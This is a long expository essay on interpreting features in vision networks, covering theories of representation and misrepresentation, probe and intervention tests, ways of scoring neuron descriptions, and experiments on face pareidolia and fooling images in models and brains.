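Here H(R) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the feature will fire on a randomly drawn photograph, and H(R | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once we know whether the description fits the photograph. "Horse" carries 0.29 bits of information about the firing, while "horse or cow at night" carries 0.45. No description can carry more than H(R), which is 0.53 bits. A list of the 120 photographs on which the feature fired would carry all 0.53, so an interpreter who always prefers the more informative description will end up with that list.

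New photographs don't settle what the feature represents either. If the interpreter brightens the picture of the cow and the feature stops firing, someone who thinks it represents "horse" will say that the network no longer makes the mistake. Someone who thinks it represents "horse or cow at night" will say that the picture no longer shows a cow at night.

It is easy to mistake an error for a second meaning. Wentworth warns that even the true horse feature might look highly polysemantic because the network is wrong about some pictures. Some units really do have several meanings, like the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1, and superposition also produces mixed responses. But an interpreter who tries to split the horse feature into parts may be looking for a "cow at night" component that doesn't exist.

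A description can be in doubt even when the feature fires on nothing unexpected. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses a network for classifying scenes such as airfields and hangars, in which researchers found a unit they described as detecting airplanes. The network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane, and both descriptions fit the same region of the photograph. The researchers had used network dissection, which compares the region where a unit fires most with regions that a segmentation program has labeled with concepts from a fixed list. The best match may be wrong because the right concept isn't on the list. Räz recommends combining several methods and using synthetic images. A synthetic picture of a shiny barred tube that isn't a plane could help decide between the two descriptions, because a unit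 that detects only planes shouldn't fire on it. No picture could decide between "horse" and "horse or cow at night" as long as the interpreter is free to extend the "or" to fit whatever the feature does.

### What training selected the feature for

Fred Dretske, who tried to explain representation in terms of information, held that a state can carry the information that a horse is present only if a horse is present. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, misrepresentation would be impossible if states could represent only the information they carry. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, which allows it to misrepresent when it fails to perform that function.

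Ruth Millikan argued that a thing's function comes from its history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that has stopped still has that function. Teleosemantic theories derive a representation's content from this kind of function.

Wentworth applies the idea to machine learning. If the feature lowered the loss during training by firing on pictures labeled "horse", then training selected it for detecting horses, and its response to the cow is a malfunction. To establish this, the interpreter has to study the training as well as the finished network. Wentworth isn't sure this is the right solution, but values it because, unlike correlational methods, it at least addresses misrepresentation.

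A commenter on the dialogue asked whether a brain region that responds to horses and to cows at night is a broken horse detector or a working detector of both. If none of the person's ancestors saw a cow at night, evolution never selected against the response. Similarly, training never selected against it in a classifier whose training images included no cows at night. The commenter suggested looking at future selection instead. If a friend points out the cow's horns and the region stops responding to cows at night, the earlier response counts as a malfunction. This test is of little use for a classifier whose weights stay fixed after training.

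Another commenter doubted that individual components have functions of this kind, because training selects for the whole network's performance. A network could recognize objects perfectly with components such as "horse or night cow or submarine" if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Supporters of teleosemantics also disagree among themselves. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that some of them would usually deny that a state misrepresents anything when the fault lies in the surroundings. On their view, the feature may have worked properly in bad light.

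A theory that relies on evolution alone has trouble with machines. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of a person, called Swampman. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so such a theory implies that its internal states represent nothing. Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning as well as natural selection. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it as Swampman learned from success and failure. On this view, a trained network can have functions too.

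Shea also asks which correlation explains the system's success at its task. The classifier learned to answer "horse" when shown horses. The feature's correlation with horses helps explain how it does this, and its correlation with cows at night does not, so the content is "horse" even if training never penalized the response to the cow. This answers the objection about the missing cows better than past selection alone can. But it doesn't decide between "horse" and "horse-shaped outline", since both correlations help explain the success. It also requires the interpreter to say what the task is, which can be hard for a model that has been through several kinds of training. CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with texts, and people later used it to classify.

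### What the rest of the network does with it

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish internal states that only carry information from those that the rest of the system could use and those that it does use. Part of the human brain responds to faces, and they suppose for the sake of argument that it responds the same way to objects that look like faces, such as an electrical outlet. If representing means carrying information, this area represents "face or face-like object" and makes no mistake when it responds to the outlet. But the response is a mistake relative to the task of identifying other people.

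An interpreter can apply the same idea to the cow by looking at the later layers. If they raise the class score for "horse" when the feature fires, whatever animal activated it, then the network uses the feature as a sign of horses. But one commenter on the dialogue pointed out that later layers may correct specific errors. For example, a horn feature might cancel the horse feature's effect on the final answer. The network would then be using the horse feature as provisional evidence, and "looks like a horse so far" may describe it better than "horse".

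The error can also come from the later layers. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses who reaches to one side of an object, even though their visual system preserves information about where it is. They call this misuse. CLIP's "piggy bank" error is similar, since the finance unit fired as described.

Another commenter proposed that firing on the cow is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions. Someone who sees a dark shape and expects a torch to reveal a horse is wrong if it reveals a cow. But someone who thinks brown fur and black and white spots are equally likely has made no mistake, and "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what the perception meant. The commenter added that people can mistake a comet for a star even though evolution never selected them for telling the two apart, so "mistaken" can't be defined in terms of function.

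An ordinary classifier makes few predictions of this kind, because it outputs only class scores. Wentworth's own version of the case instead involves a network that removes noise from images. It might turn a noisy picture of a cow at night into a clear picture of a horse, and anyone could see what it got wrong. One problem with the prediction view is that a feature whose firing has no effect on any prediction could never be mistaken. The view also assumes that the output has a meaning. For a classifier, people supply that meaning when they name the categories. Petersen similarly argues that a cat classifier errs by a standard that we bring to it and not "by its own lights".

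The answers differ most clearly when the details of the case change. In each row below, the feature fires on the same photograph of a cow.

| Training and answer | Correlation | Function from training | Use by later layers | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cows at night in training; the network answers "horse" | No error | Error on Shea's view; disputed if only past selection counts | Error | Error |
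| No cows at night in training; a horn feature intervenes and the network answers "cow" | No error | As above | No error | No error |
| Annotators labelled cows at night "horse"; the network answers "horse" | No error | No error | Error | Right about the class label, wrong about the animal |
| Annotators labelled them "cow", but the response survived training; the network answers "horse" | No error | Error | Error | Error |

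How later layers use a feature is the most practical of these standards for tracing misclassifications, because an interpreter can test it on the finished network, often without knowing what was in the training set. Explaining why the network acquired the response still requires looking at the training data, especially if the network may have learned the mistake from the annotators.

### Testing what an activation represents

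Interpreters use the word "feature" for two things that it helps to separate before testing. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (Williams, 2024) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the thing inside the network that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. For the horse feature, the vehicle is a direction in a layer's activations and the content is the property of being a horse. The disjunction problem concerns content, but an interpreter can also have the wrong vehicle. One commenter on the dialogue observed that if an SAE feature for cats fires on raccoons, the SAE may have learned a slightly wrong direction. The network's own cat detector might not respond to raccoons at all.

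Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding writes mainly about language models but intends the arguments to apply to a wide class of networks.

The interpreter trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a layer's activations and predicts whether the picture shows a horse. If the probe succeeds on pictures that weren't in its training data, the activations carry that information.

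To test whether the network uses the information about horses, the interpreter then alters the activations so that probes become less certain whether there is a horse, while probes for other properties, such as darkness or grass, still give the same predictions. If the network gets worse at recognizing horses, it was using the information. If it starts confusing cars with boats instead, the change probably disturbed something else.

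*Misrepresentation.* For the cow, the interpreter alters the activations to bring the probes' predictions closer to the truth, again leaving other properties alone. Let h be the activations, a(h) the altered activations, g a probe and p the true answer. The requirement is

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the truth. The true answer is "no horse", so D is simply −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to "no horse". Raising that probability from 0.05 to 0.95 lowers D from 4.3 bits to 0.07. If the network's answer then changes from "horse" to "cow", the original activations misrepresented the cow. If the answer stays the same, the error may arise elsewhere, or the later layers may read the activations in a way that the probes don't capture.

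The interpreter has to specify the task, which supplies the standard of correctness that correlation lacks. But the test's reliability depends on its controls. Many probes could approximate how the later layers use the activations, and nobody can check every other property that the change might affect. Harding suggests training several probes for each property and controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations. For the cow, darkness is an obvious property to control for, because if the change also made the later layers process the scene as brighter, that alone might correct the answer.

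Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to making misrepresentation a criterion. A map of Toronto helps a driver who lines it up with a compass and reliably misleads one who holds it the wrong way round. A map that shows only the highways correctly still works for someone who stays on the highways. So a correct representation can lead to failure, and an incorrect one to success. This is a good objection to a definition of representation, but not to Harding's test for a single error. If anything, it gives the interpreter a reason to run the test, because the wrong answer alone doesn't show that the feature misrepresented the cow.

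### Counting false alarms and misses

Interventions take work, so interpreters usually begin by scoring how well a description fits. A false alarm is a photograph that makes the feature fire but doesn't fit the description, and a miss is one that fits the description but doesn't make the feature fire. The table scores four descriptions of the horse feature on the 1,000 invented photographs, assuming that 50 of the horses are brown and that the feature fires on all 50. Overlap is the number of photographs that both fit the description and make the feature fire, divided by the number that do at least one.

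| Description | Photographs it fits | False alarms | Misses | Share of firings covered | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown horse | 50 | 70 | 0 | 42% | 0.42 |
| Horse | 100 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 0.69 |
| Horse or cow | 200 | 0 | 80 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Horse or cow at night | 140 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 0.86 |

Counting only misses or only false alarms can be misleading. "Brown horse" has no misses because it is too narrow, and "horse or cow" has no false alarms because it is too broad. Overall accuracy isn't much better for a feature that rarely fires, because a description that fits no photograph would still be right about the 880 of the 1,000 on which the feature doesn't fire.

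Suppose the interpreter looks only at the twenty photographs with the highest activations. If the feature fires most strongly on clearly lit horses and more weakly on cows at night, all twenty show horses. The labels "horse", "horse or cow" and "horse or cow at night" then all score 20 out of 20. The top twenty exclude the 30 false alarms, which rank lower, and the misses, because the feature didn't fire on them.

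Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this common check in effect measures only the share of firings that the description covers. They call this share recall, because they treat the firing as the truth and the description as a prediction of it. To find out which scores are reliable, they made correct descriptions either too narrow, by randomly removing about half of the inputs each one fitted, or too broad, by adding random inputs until it fitted about twice as many. A good score should fall in both cases, but recall never fell when they made the description too broad. Of 18 measures, only five passed every test, among them overlap and the ordinary correlation between description and activation.

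Adding a few random pictures to the top ones doesn't solve the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues used correlation to score descriptions on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 drawn at random. The score fell for only 60% of the overly broad descriptions, compared with 99.9% when they drew all the inputs at random. If a feature seldom fires, 25 random pictures are unlikely to include many of the cases where a broad description is wrong.

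Even a reliable score does not solve the disjunction problem. The overlap score is higher for "horse or cow at night" (0.86) than for "horse" (0.69). Oikarinen and colleagues count a description as too narrow if it captures only one of several concepts that a unit responds to. This is right if the feature has two meanings, but if the responses to cows are mistakes, the correct description, "horse", gets a lower score because of them. It is safer to report the apparent false alarms separately, with the condition under which they occur ("30 of the 40 cows at night"), and then use an intervention to test whether they are errors.

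Researchers can also test a description by generating pictures from it. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, using computer models that stand in for the neurons. Each neuron has one description of what activates it and another of what suppresses it. In the area called V4, pictures generated from the activating descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and those from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th. Random images reached these thresholds for about 10% of neurons. Testing for suppression improves on looking at top images. But a generated horse can confirm only that horses activate a feature, and researchers would generate a cow at night only if they already suspected that it activates the feature too. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on generated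 images tend to favour descriptions that are too narrow.

### Finding what made the feature fire

An apparent false alarm may turn out not to be an error once the interpreter knows what made the feature fire. A vision transformer's attention layers mix information from the whole image into every patch. An SAE feature has a separate activation for each patch, and it can fire most strongly on a patch that doesn't contain what it detects. Interpreters often assume that the most active patch does contain it. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature as "despair", and in one picture it fired most strongly on a patch of floor. Anyone who looked only at that patch would count a false alarm, but the cause was a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature fired only when spilled pills and a frowning face appeared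 together.

Han and colleagues' method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), works backwards from a feature's activation through the SAE encoder and the transformer to score each input patch's contribution. Several existing attribution methods can supply the scores. Han and colleagues trained an SAE on each layer of a CLIP encoder, using 500 million patches from ImageNet. To test the scores, they added patches to a blank image in order of score and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. Patches chosen by CaFE restored it much faster than patches chosen for their high activation. This advantage held across the layers, and CaFE did modestly better even for features that fire where their object is. AttnLRP, an attribution method designed for transformers, performed best.

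Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer for cases where the strongest activation was in a different place from its cause. They found few before layer 9, but about 14% at layer 22. They acknowledge that their judgement of what counts as a mismatch is subjective, but the result suggests that in late layers the location of a feature's activation often doesn't show what caused it. CaFE can correct descriptions as well as locations. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also required eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description.

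For the cow at night, CaFE might show that the outline of the back and legs made the feature fire. The interpreter would then know which part of the picture to alter and could predict similar errors with other animals of that shape. But this finding would fit both "horse" and "horse or cow at night", because CaFE identifies what causes an activation, not what it represents.

Finding the right region also doesn't settle which of its properties matters. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) discuss a feature that fires on birds with pale tail feathers. The images that activated it most did not show whether it tracked the tail's colour, the tail's pose or the fact that the bird was flying. When they strengthened the feature inside the network and used a decoder to turn the altered activations back into a picture, the tail became whiter.

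Gu and colleagues tested how much such pictures help by asking an OpenAI model which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more, giving it different kinds of evidence about the feature. Guessing would be right half the time. On one collection of bird photographs, with features from the image encoder DINOv3, the model was right 62.8% of the time with only a written description and 66.3% with the top images. Adding images with low activations raised this to 73.0%, and adding the reconstructed pictures raised it to 74.8%. The reconstructions improved accuracy in seven of eight such comparisons and lowered it slightly in the other, which used ImageNet with DINOv3.

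The low score for written descriptions shows that a phrase like "pale tail feathers" may convey little about a feature. The largest gain came from the images with low activations, which take very little effort to collect. The reconstructions require more caution because when Gu and colleagues tried to strengthen or weaken a single patch feature, its activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

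## Testing responses to faces and objects that are not there

People who see a face in an electrical outlet still know that it is an outlet. When a model labels the outlet a face, it may be responding to the arrangement of the slots, to slot-like shapes in any arrangement, to texture or to the wording of the question. It may even give the same answer for a blank picture. Each cause requires a different explanation of the model's features, and a researcher can't identify the cause from the answer alone. Illusory faces are useful for separating the causes because a researcher can break up the arrangement while keeping most of the rest of the picture.

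### Illusory faces and face detectors

*Seeing Faces in Things* introduces FacesInThings, a dataset of roughly 5,000 photographs with a box drawn around the illusory face in each. Mark Hamilton and colleagues found the photographs by searching a huge web collection with phrases such as "accidental faces" and removing pictures that showed real people or animals. They then tested RetinaFace, a face detector trained on photographs of people. They measured its average precision, which reaches 100% if the detector finds every face and is more confident about all of them than about any false alarm. A small version scored 7.9% and a larger one 2.8%.

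More training on human faces raised these scores to only 9.8% for the small detector and 3.6% for the large one. Training on animal faces raised them to 16.7% and 15.4%, and training on illusory faces to 33.9% and 27.1%. Animal faces closed about 29% of the gap between human-face and illusory-face training for the small detector, and about half of it for the large one. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see faces in things partly because their ancestors needed to spot animals. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a detector trained on more varied faces accepts more varied things as faces.

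Training on pictures of animals isn't essential, though. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained to recognize objects, retrained only their last layer to sort pictures into faces and objects, and showed them 300 photographs of illusory faces. The networks classified 13% to 20% of these as faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the networks on a smaller collection without pictures of people. When they also removed the animals, three of the five networks still classified illusory faces as faces significantly more often than ordinary objects.

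One of those three, DenseNet169, called 20% of the illusory faces "face" in the first experiment and 52% after training without people or animals. Its rate for ordinary objects also rose, from 6% to 41%, so the difference between the two kinds of picture shrank from 14 percentage points to 11. Without the comparison with ordinary objects, the higher rate for illusory faces would look like a large increase in pareidolia.

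Some models don't respond to illusory objects that people see. In *Diamonds in the Sky*, Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026) ran CLIP and OneFormer, which outlines and names objects, on 250 pieces of cloud. Neither model detected an animal in any of them, although 60% of the people surveyed about one cloud picture saw a sheep or a horse in it. This is a reason to check that a model responds to an illusory object before looking for the feature responsible.

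### A region and its three controls

Ordinary objects differ from illusory faces in many ways besides lacking a face. To control for these differences, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020, *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*) paired each illusory face with a similar picture of a similar object with no face in it. Chen and colleagues instead take their controls from the same photograph as the face.

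They start from a face-like region in FacesInThings and ask a model whether it is human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The dataset's annotators had already recorded what kind of face they saw, and the main comparisons use 400 regions that they did not read as human. Each region has three controls. The background control is a crop from elsewhere in the photograph, so it has the same lighting and camera but no face. For the shuffled control, a program cuts the region into an 8 × 8 grid and rearranges the tiles, which preserves colours and fine texture. The mean-colour control is a flat patch of the region's average colour. If p_r is the share of regions that the model calls "Human" and p_c is the share for one of the controls, the measure is

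Δ_c = p_r − p_c

A model that responds to the arrangement should have a clearly positive Δ for all three controls. The table gives the percentage of "Human" answers when the question describes each category as a kind of face, such as "a human face". LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM are chat models that accept pictures. The last model is a vision transformer that receives no text and picks the category whose annotated examples have representations most similar to that of the picture.

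| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled | Mean colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP, larger version | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| Vision transformer | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL call a similar share of the regions human, but this doesn't show that they share a broad face feature, because their answers change differently when the face is removed. For LLaVA-1.5, Δ is 59.0 − 25.0 = 34 points against the shuffled regions and 59 points against the flat patches, so most of its "Human" answers depend on something that shuffling destroys. For Qwen2-VL, the same differences are −7.8 and −48.8 points, which means it answered "Human" more often for the shuffled regions and flat patches than for the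 original regions.

Qwen2-VL seems to answer "Human" by default. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 of the flat patches in a few words, it described a person every time, typically standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same description and the same answer when they sent the question with no picture. Moving "human" to the end of the list of categories did not change the answer.

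SmolVLM shows the opposite pattern. It rarely calls an illusory face human, but it almost never calls a control human, and it calls 93% of real faces human. A model that rarely calls illusory faces human can therefore still clearly favor faces over controls, and one that often does so may have no such preference.

The smaller version of CLIP classified 86% of the shuffled regions as human, but only 70.6% of photographs of real people. The edges between tiles can't be the whole explanation, because it also classified 84% of heavily blurred regions as human, and those have no such edges. CLIP has to assign each picture to one of the texts, and hardly any picture matches "none of the above", so it assigns the shuffled tiles to one of the four kinds of face.

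Shuffling the tiles of an 8 × 8 grid breaks up the parts of a face as well as their arrangement, which limits what even the clear result for LLaVA-1.5 can show. A window that serves as an eye and takes up a quarter of the region's width, for example, spans at least two tiles across, and shuffling scatters the pieces. The drop from 59% to 25% shows that LLaVA-1.5 uses something larger than a tile, but that could be the whole arrangement or just one intact eye.

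### Changing the words and keeping the picture

Chen and colleagues also varied the question but kept the pictures the same. One version listed only the five category names. Another, used for the table above, described each category as a kind of face. A third added that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, and widened "human" to include any "human-like face pattern".

When given only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 called 11% of the regions and 12% of the flat patches human, so it showed no preference for faces. Adding the descriptions produced the strong preference in the table. Under the widest wording, the rate on regions rose to 96.2%, but the preference disappeared because the model also called every shuffled region and every flat patch human. A researcher who chose the wording that produced the most pareidolia would therefore have chosen the one whose answers had least to do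 with faces. Qwen2-VL's default answer also depends on the wording, since it called none of the flat patches human when given only the category names.

A change of wording had the reverse effect on CLIP. Chen and colleagues gave it four texts per category and described "other" in concrete terms, such as "household objects without a face". The smaller version now classified 36.2% of the regions as human, along with 22.0% of the shuffled ones and none of the flat patches. Its Δ against shuffled regions went from −67.2 points to +14.2. CLIP's image encoder never receives the text, so each picture had the same vector under both wordings. An interpreter who looked in the image encoder for a new face feature to explain the preference for faces would therefore find none.

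Several models may also call animal-like and cartoon-like faces human because of how they learn the word "face". Chen and colleagues suggest that they learn it from captions in which the face usually belongs to a person. In CLIP's text encoder, the phrase "a face" is closer to "a human face" than to any of the other four descriptions. If so, a model could detect the face-like arrangement correctly and be wrong only in how it names it.

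### Which training leads a network to the eyes

Gupta and Dobs (2025) asked in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* what a network must learn before it uses the same parts of an illusory face as people do. They trained five networks of the same design. One learned both to identify individual people and to categorize objects. The others learned only one of these tasks, or one of them together with a coarser task, such as telling whether a picture shows a face.

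Gupta and Dobs then covered parts of 32 illusory faces to see which pixels supported the answer "face". In the network trained on both full tasks, 72% of the pixels in the "eyes" and 67% of those in the "mouth" supported it. In the network trained only to identify people, 46% of the eye pixels supported "face" and 52% supported "object". The network trained only on object categories relied on the mouth (64%) but not on the eyes (42%). Since earlier work found that people rely mostly on the eyes, they conclude that human-like pareidolia may come from learning to recognize individual faces among many kinds of object.

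Their comparison with brain activity gives this conclusion less support. They measured how well each network's pattern of similarities between pictures matched the pattern in magnetic recordings from 22 people. The best correlation was 0.13 for the network trained on both full tasks and 0.14 for the one trained on objects alone. Learning to identify people changed which parts the network used but did not improve its overall match with the recordings.

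In the later layers of the network trained on both tasks, illusory faces were closer to real faces than the matched objects were, but they were even closer to the matched objects than to real faces. So this network also didn't simply mistake the objects for faces. A network can represent both that the outlet looks like a face and that it is an outlet, until the last layer produces a single label.

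Covering an eye both removes the part and spoils the arrangement, so these experiments can't show which of the two the network needs. To find out, a researcher has to move the eye without damaging it.

### Face cells and rearranged objects

Neuroscientists have done this with monkeys. Part of the macaque's visual cortex contains "face cells", which respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, recorded from 371 sites in two areas of this cortex in eight macaques. They showed the animals 100 illusory faces, each with a matched object. They measured selectivity by d′, the difference between a site's average responses to two kinds of picture, in standard deviations. Sites that strongly preferred real faces also preferred illusory ones, with an average d′ of 0.3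 in the central area and 0.53 in the anterior area, which lies further along the visual pathway.

Sharma and colleagues also cut each picture into quarters and rearranged them, which left most eyes and mouths whole. People's ratings of how easily they could see a face fell from 7.2 to 1.8 out of 10. For the pictures that people rated, the monkeys' sites kept 37% of their selectivity in the central area and 57% in the anterior area, while people kept 15%, so the cells may not be making the same mistake as people. Sites with no strong preference for faces lost selectivity too, so even the loss that did occur may have little to do with the arrangement of a face.

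When the quarters were shown one at a time, those containing the "eyes" accounted for 75% of the selectivity in the central area and 78% in the anterior area. People see an isolated eye quarter as just a bolt or an egg yolk, and they rated it 1.1 out of 10 for how face-like it looked. Their ratings explained about 2% or less of the variation in the face-selective sites' responses to different illusory faces.

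Sharma and colleagues then predicted each site's responses using an object-recognition network fitted only to the site's responses to pictures without real or illusory faces. The predicted and measured preferences for illusory faces had a correlation of 0.71 in the central area and 0.76 in the anterior area. A site's preferences among ordinary objects, perhaps for dark round spots or certain contrasts, were enough to predict much of its apparent pareidolia.

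"Face detector" may still be a fair name for what such a cell contributes, since eye-like parts are good evidence of a face. (Whether the name also describes what the cell represents depends on the theories of representation discussed earlier.) But the name is misleading about what makes the cell fire, and would lead an interpreter to expect no response when the parts are out of place.

Recordings from people do provide good evidence that illusory and real faces engage the same brain regions. Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, used electrodes implanted in 44 patients with epilepsy. The patients saw six pictures a second, and every sixth picture showed a face-like object, so any activity that recurred once a second was a response to what set those objects apart. Of the recording contacts that responded selectively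 to face-like objects, 89% also responded selectively, and more strongly, to human faces. This doesn't contradict the macaque results, because the researchers compared face-like objects with other objects and not with rearranged versions of the same ones. It is also unclear whether monkeys see these illusions as people do.

### Fooling images and the choice of labels

Fooling images raise a similar problem, except that people usually see no object in them. If people can still guess the network's answer, the network is probably using something visible. Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had named each picture. In most of the eight experiments, they asked participants to guess that name. The table shows the share of participants that Zhou and Firestone counted as above chance, alongside the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated for the same experiments.

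| Pictures | Choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same | 48 labels, say what the picture is | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static | Eight images for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
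| Altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

On the altered digits, 89% of participants did better than guessing, but the average participant agreed with the network on only 16% of them. People have some idea of what the network responds to, though usually a vague one.

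As the earlier "volcano" image shows, average agreement also depends on which wrong labels (foils) are offered. If k of the labels fit what a participant can see, and the participant picks among them at random, the chance of matching the network is 1/k. Random foils may leave only one label that fits, while foils that all fit the picture reduce the chance to that of guessing.

Zhou and Firestone anticipated this problem, so one of their experiments used the network's second-ranked label as the foil. For a golden blob that the network labelled a bagel, the alternative was "pretzel". People agreed with the network less often, but still more than chance would predict. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network's confidence in its first label was over 99%, so its second needn't be the one that people would find hardest to rule out.

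The choice of images matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had made five fooling images for each category, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the category. New participants who saw the most convincing images agreed with the network well above chance, while those who saw the least convincing ones agreed with it below chance. The network was equally confident about both sets. If it had a penguin feature like a person's idea of a penguin, all five penguin images should have looked at least a little like penguins to people.

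For images that look like static, the result depended on how the images were made. Participants did better than chance on Zhou and Firestone's eight images, some of which have a faint object near the middle. When Dujmović and colleagues made new images by a different method, participants performed at chance overall, and no single image produced agreement reliably above chance.

Different networks can still respond consistently to such images. Dujmović and colleagues also collected 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten networks classified alike. Two networks picked at random agreed on more than 90% of them, while people choosing among well-matched labels picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance. The networks share some response to these pictures, so an interpreter should expect a systematic cause even where no everyday word describes it.

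Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and that a classifier can only give the same answer for both. Chen and colleagues' rewording suggests a simple check for CLIP, which is to add a plain description of what is visible, such as "an orange blob", to the list of categories. If CLIP scores that description highest, "bagel" was the nearest available name for a visible property. If "bagel" still scores much higher, the forced choice doesn't explain the error.

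### From the model's answer to its features

The same controls work for a single unit if we measure its activation instead of the rate of "Human" answers. If the unit is in an image encoder that never receives the question, the question's wording can't affect its activation. The test needs pictures of real faces, illusory faces and matched objects, plus copies of the illusory-face and matched-object pictures with their quarters rearranged.

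Suppose a unit fires strongly on real faces and moderately on illusory ones, and rearranging the quarters of the image lowers its response to the level for matched objects. The unit then has a broad but orderly feature, which "face-like arrangement" describes better than "human face". Its response to the outlet is not an error, and if the network answers "person", the error comes from how later layers use the feature. If the unit still prefers illusory faces after the rearrangement, the description should name the parts, as in "eye-like spots". That feature is also orderly, but it doesn't represent faces as people see them.

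Random noise offers another test. Hamilton and colleagues imagine a detector that needs four different parts (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each in its own region of the picture. Let λ be the average number of parts of each kind that a random picture puts in a region. A region passes if it contains exactly one part of the right kind, which has probability λe^(−λ), and none of the other three kinds, which has probability e^(−3λ). The chance that all four regions pass is

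P = (λe^(−4λ))⁴ = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

This probability is highest at λ = 1/4, where it is about 7 in 100,000. At λ = 1 it is about 1 in 9 million, because the picture is so crowded that wrong parts turn up everywhere. So a detector of arrangements should respond most to noise of medium complexity. A feature that needs only one eye-like part, anywhere in the picture, would respond more often as the number of parts increased, and a default answer wouldn't depend on λ.

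When Hamilton and colleagues asked people to count the faces in noise images, the counts peaked at medium complexity, as did detections by the team's retrained face detectors. This is consistent with a response to arrangement but doesn't prove it, because finer detail in real noise images also means smaller parts, and a feature for eye-like spots of one particular size could also peak. The rearranged quarters are a better test for distinguishing between these explanations.

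If a model responds to illusory faces no more than to any of the controls, its responses give no evidence of a face feature. Qwen2-VL's answers fit this pattern, since it called backgrounds human as often as face-like regions. Its answer "Human" is therefore not a reliable sign of a face. But the model may still have a face feature. Across the full dataset, it answered "Human" for 74.8% of the illusory faces that annotators had read as human and for 50.7% of the rest, so something about the pictures does affect its answers. To find out whether it detects faces internally, a researcher would have to measure its activations on the same pictures and controls.

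## Tracing a misclassification to the features that caused it

A photograph shows a mailbox in deep snow, and a classifier answers "shovel". To find the features behind this answer, an interpreter can proceed as follows:

1. Check that the class label is right and that no other label fits equally well.
2. Find the features that favour the wrong class over the right one.
3. Change those features inside the network and see whether the answer changes.
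4. Work out what in the picture made them fire.
5. Test that description on new pictures.

Each step can go wrong, and a mistake at one step carries over to the next.

### Sorting the errors

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, inspected 1,000 errors of an ImageNet classifier and divided them into five types. They then drew 400 errors at random for their experiments, which split up like this:

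| Apparent reason for the error | Number out of 400 |
|---|---|
| The wrong class looks similar | 187 |
| The network went by one part of the object | 98 |
| The network named another object in the picture | 53 |
| The network went by the surroundings | 45 |
| The class label is wrong | 17 |

Wrong class labels account for about 4% of these errors. In another 13%, the network named something that is in the picture. The network may therefore have no fault to trace in about 17% of cases.

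Shen and Huang sorted the pictures by eye, which limits what we can conclude from the other types. For example, the classifier labeled one photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no shower curtain in it. An observer can see that the curtain is missing, but not that the network relied on the rest of the bathroom. That explanation is only a guess at this stage, and the later steps have to test it.

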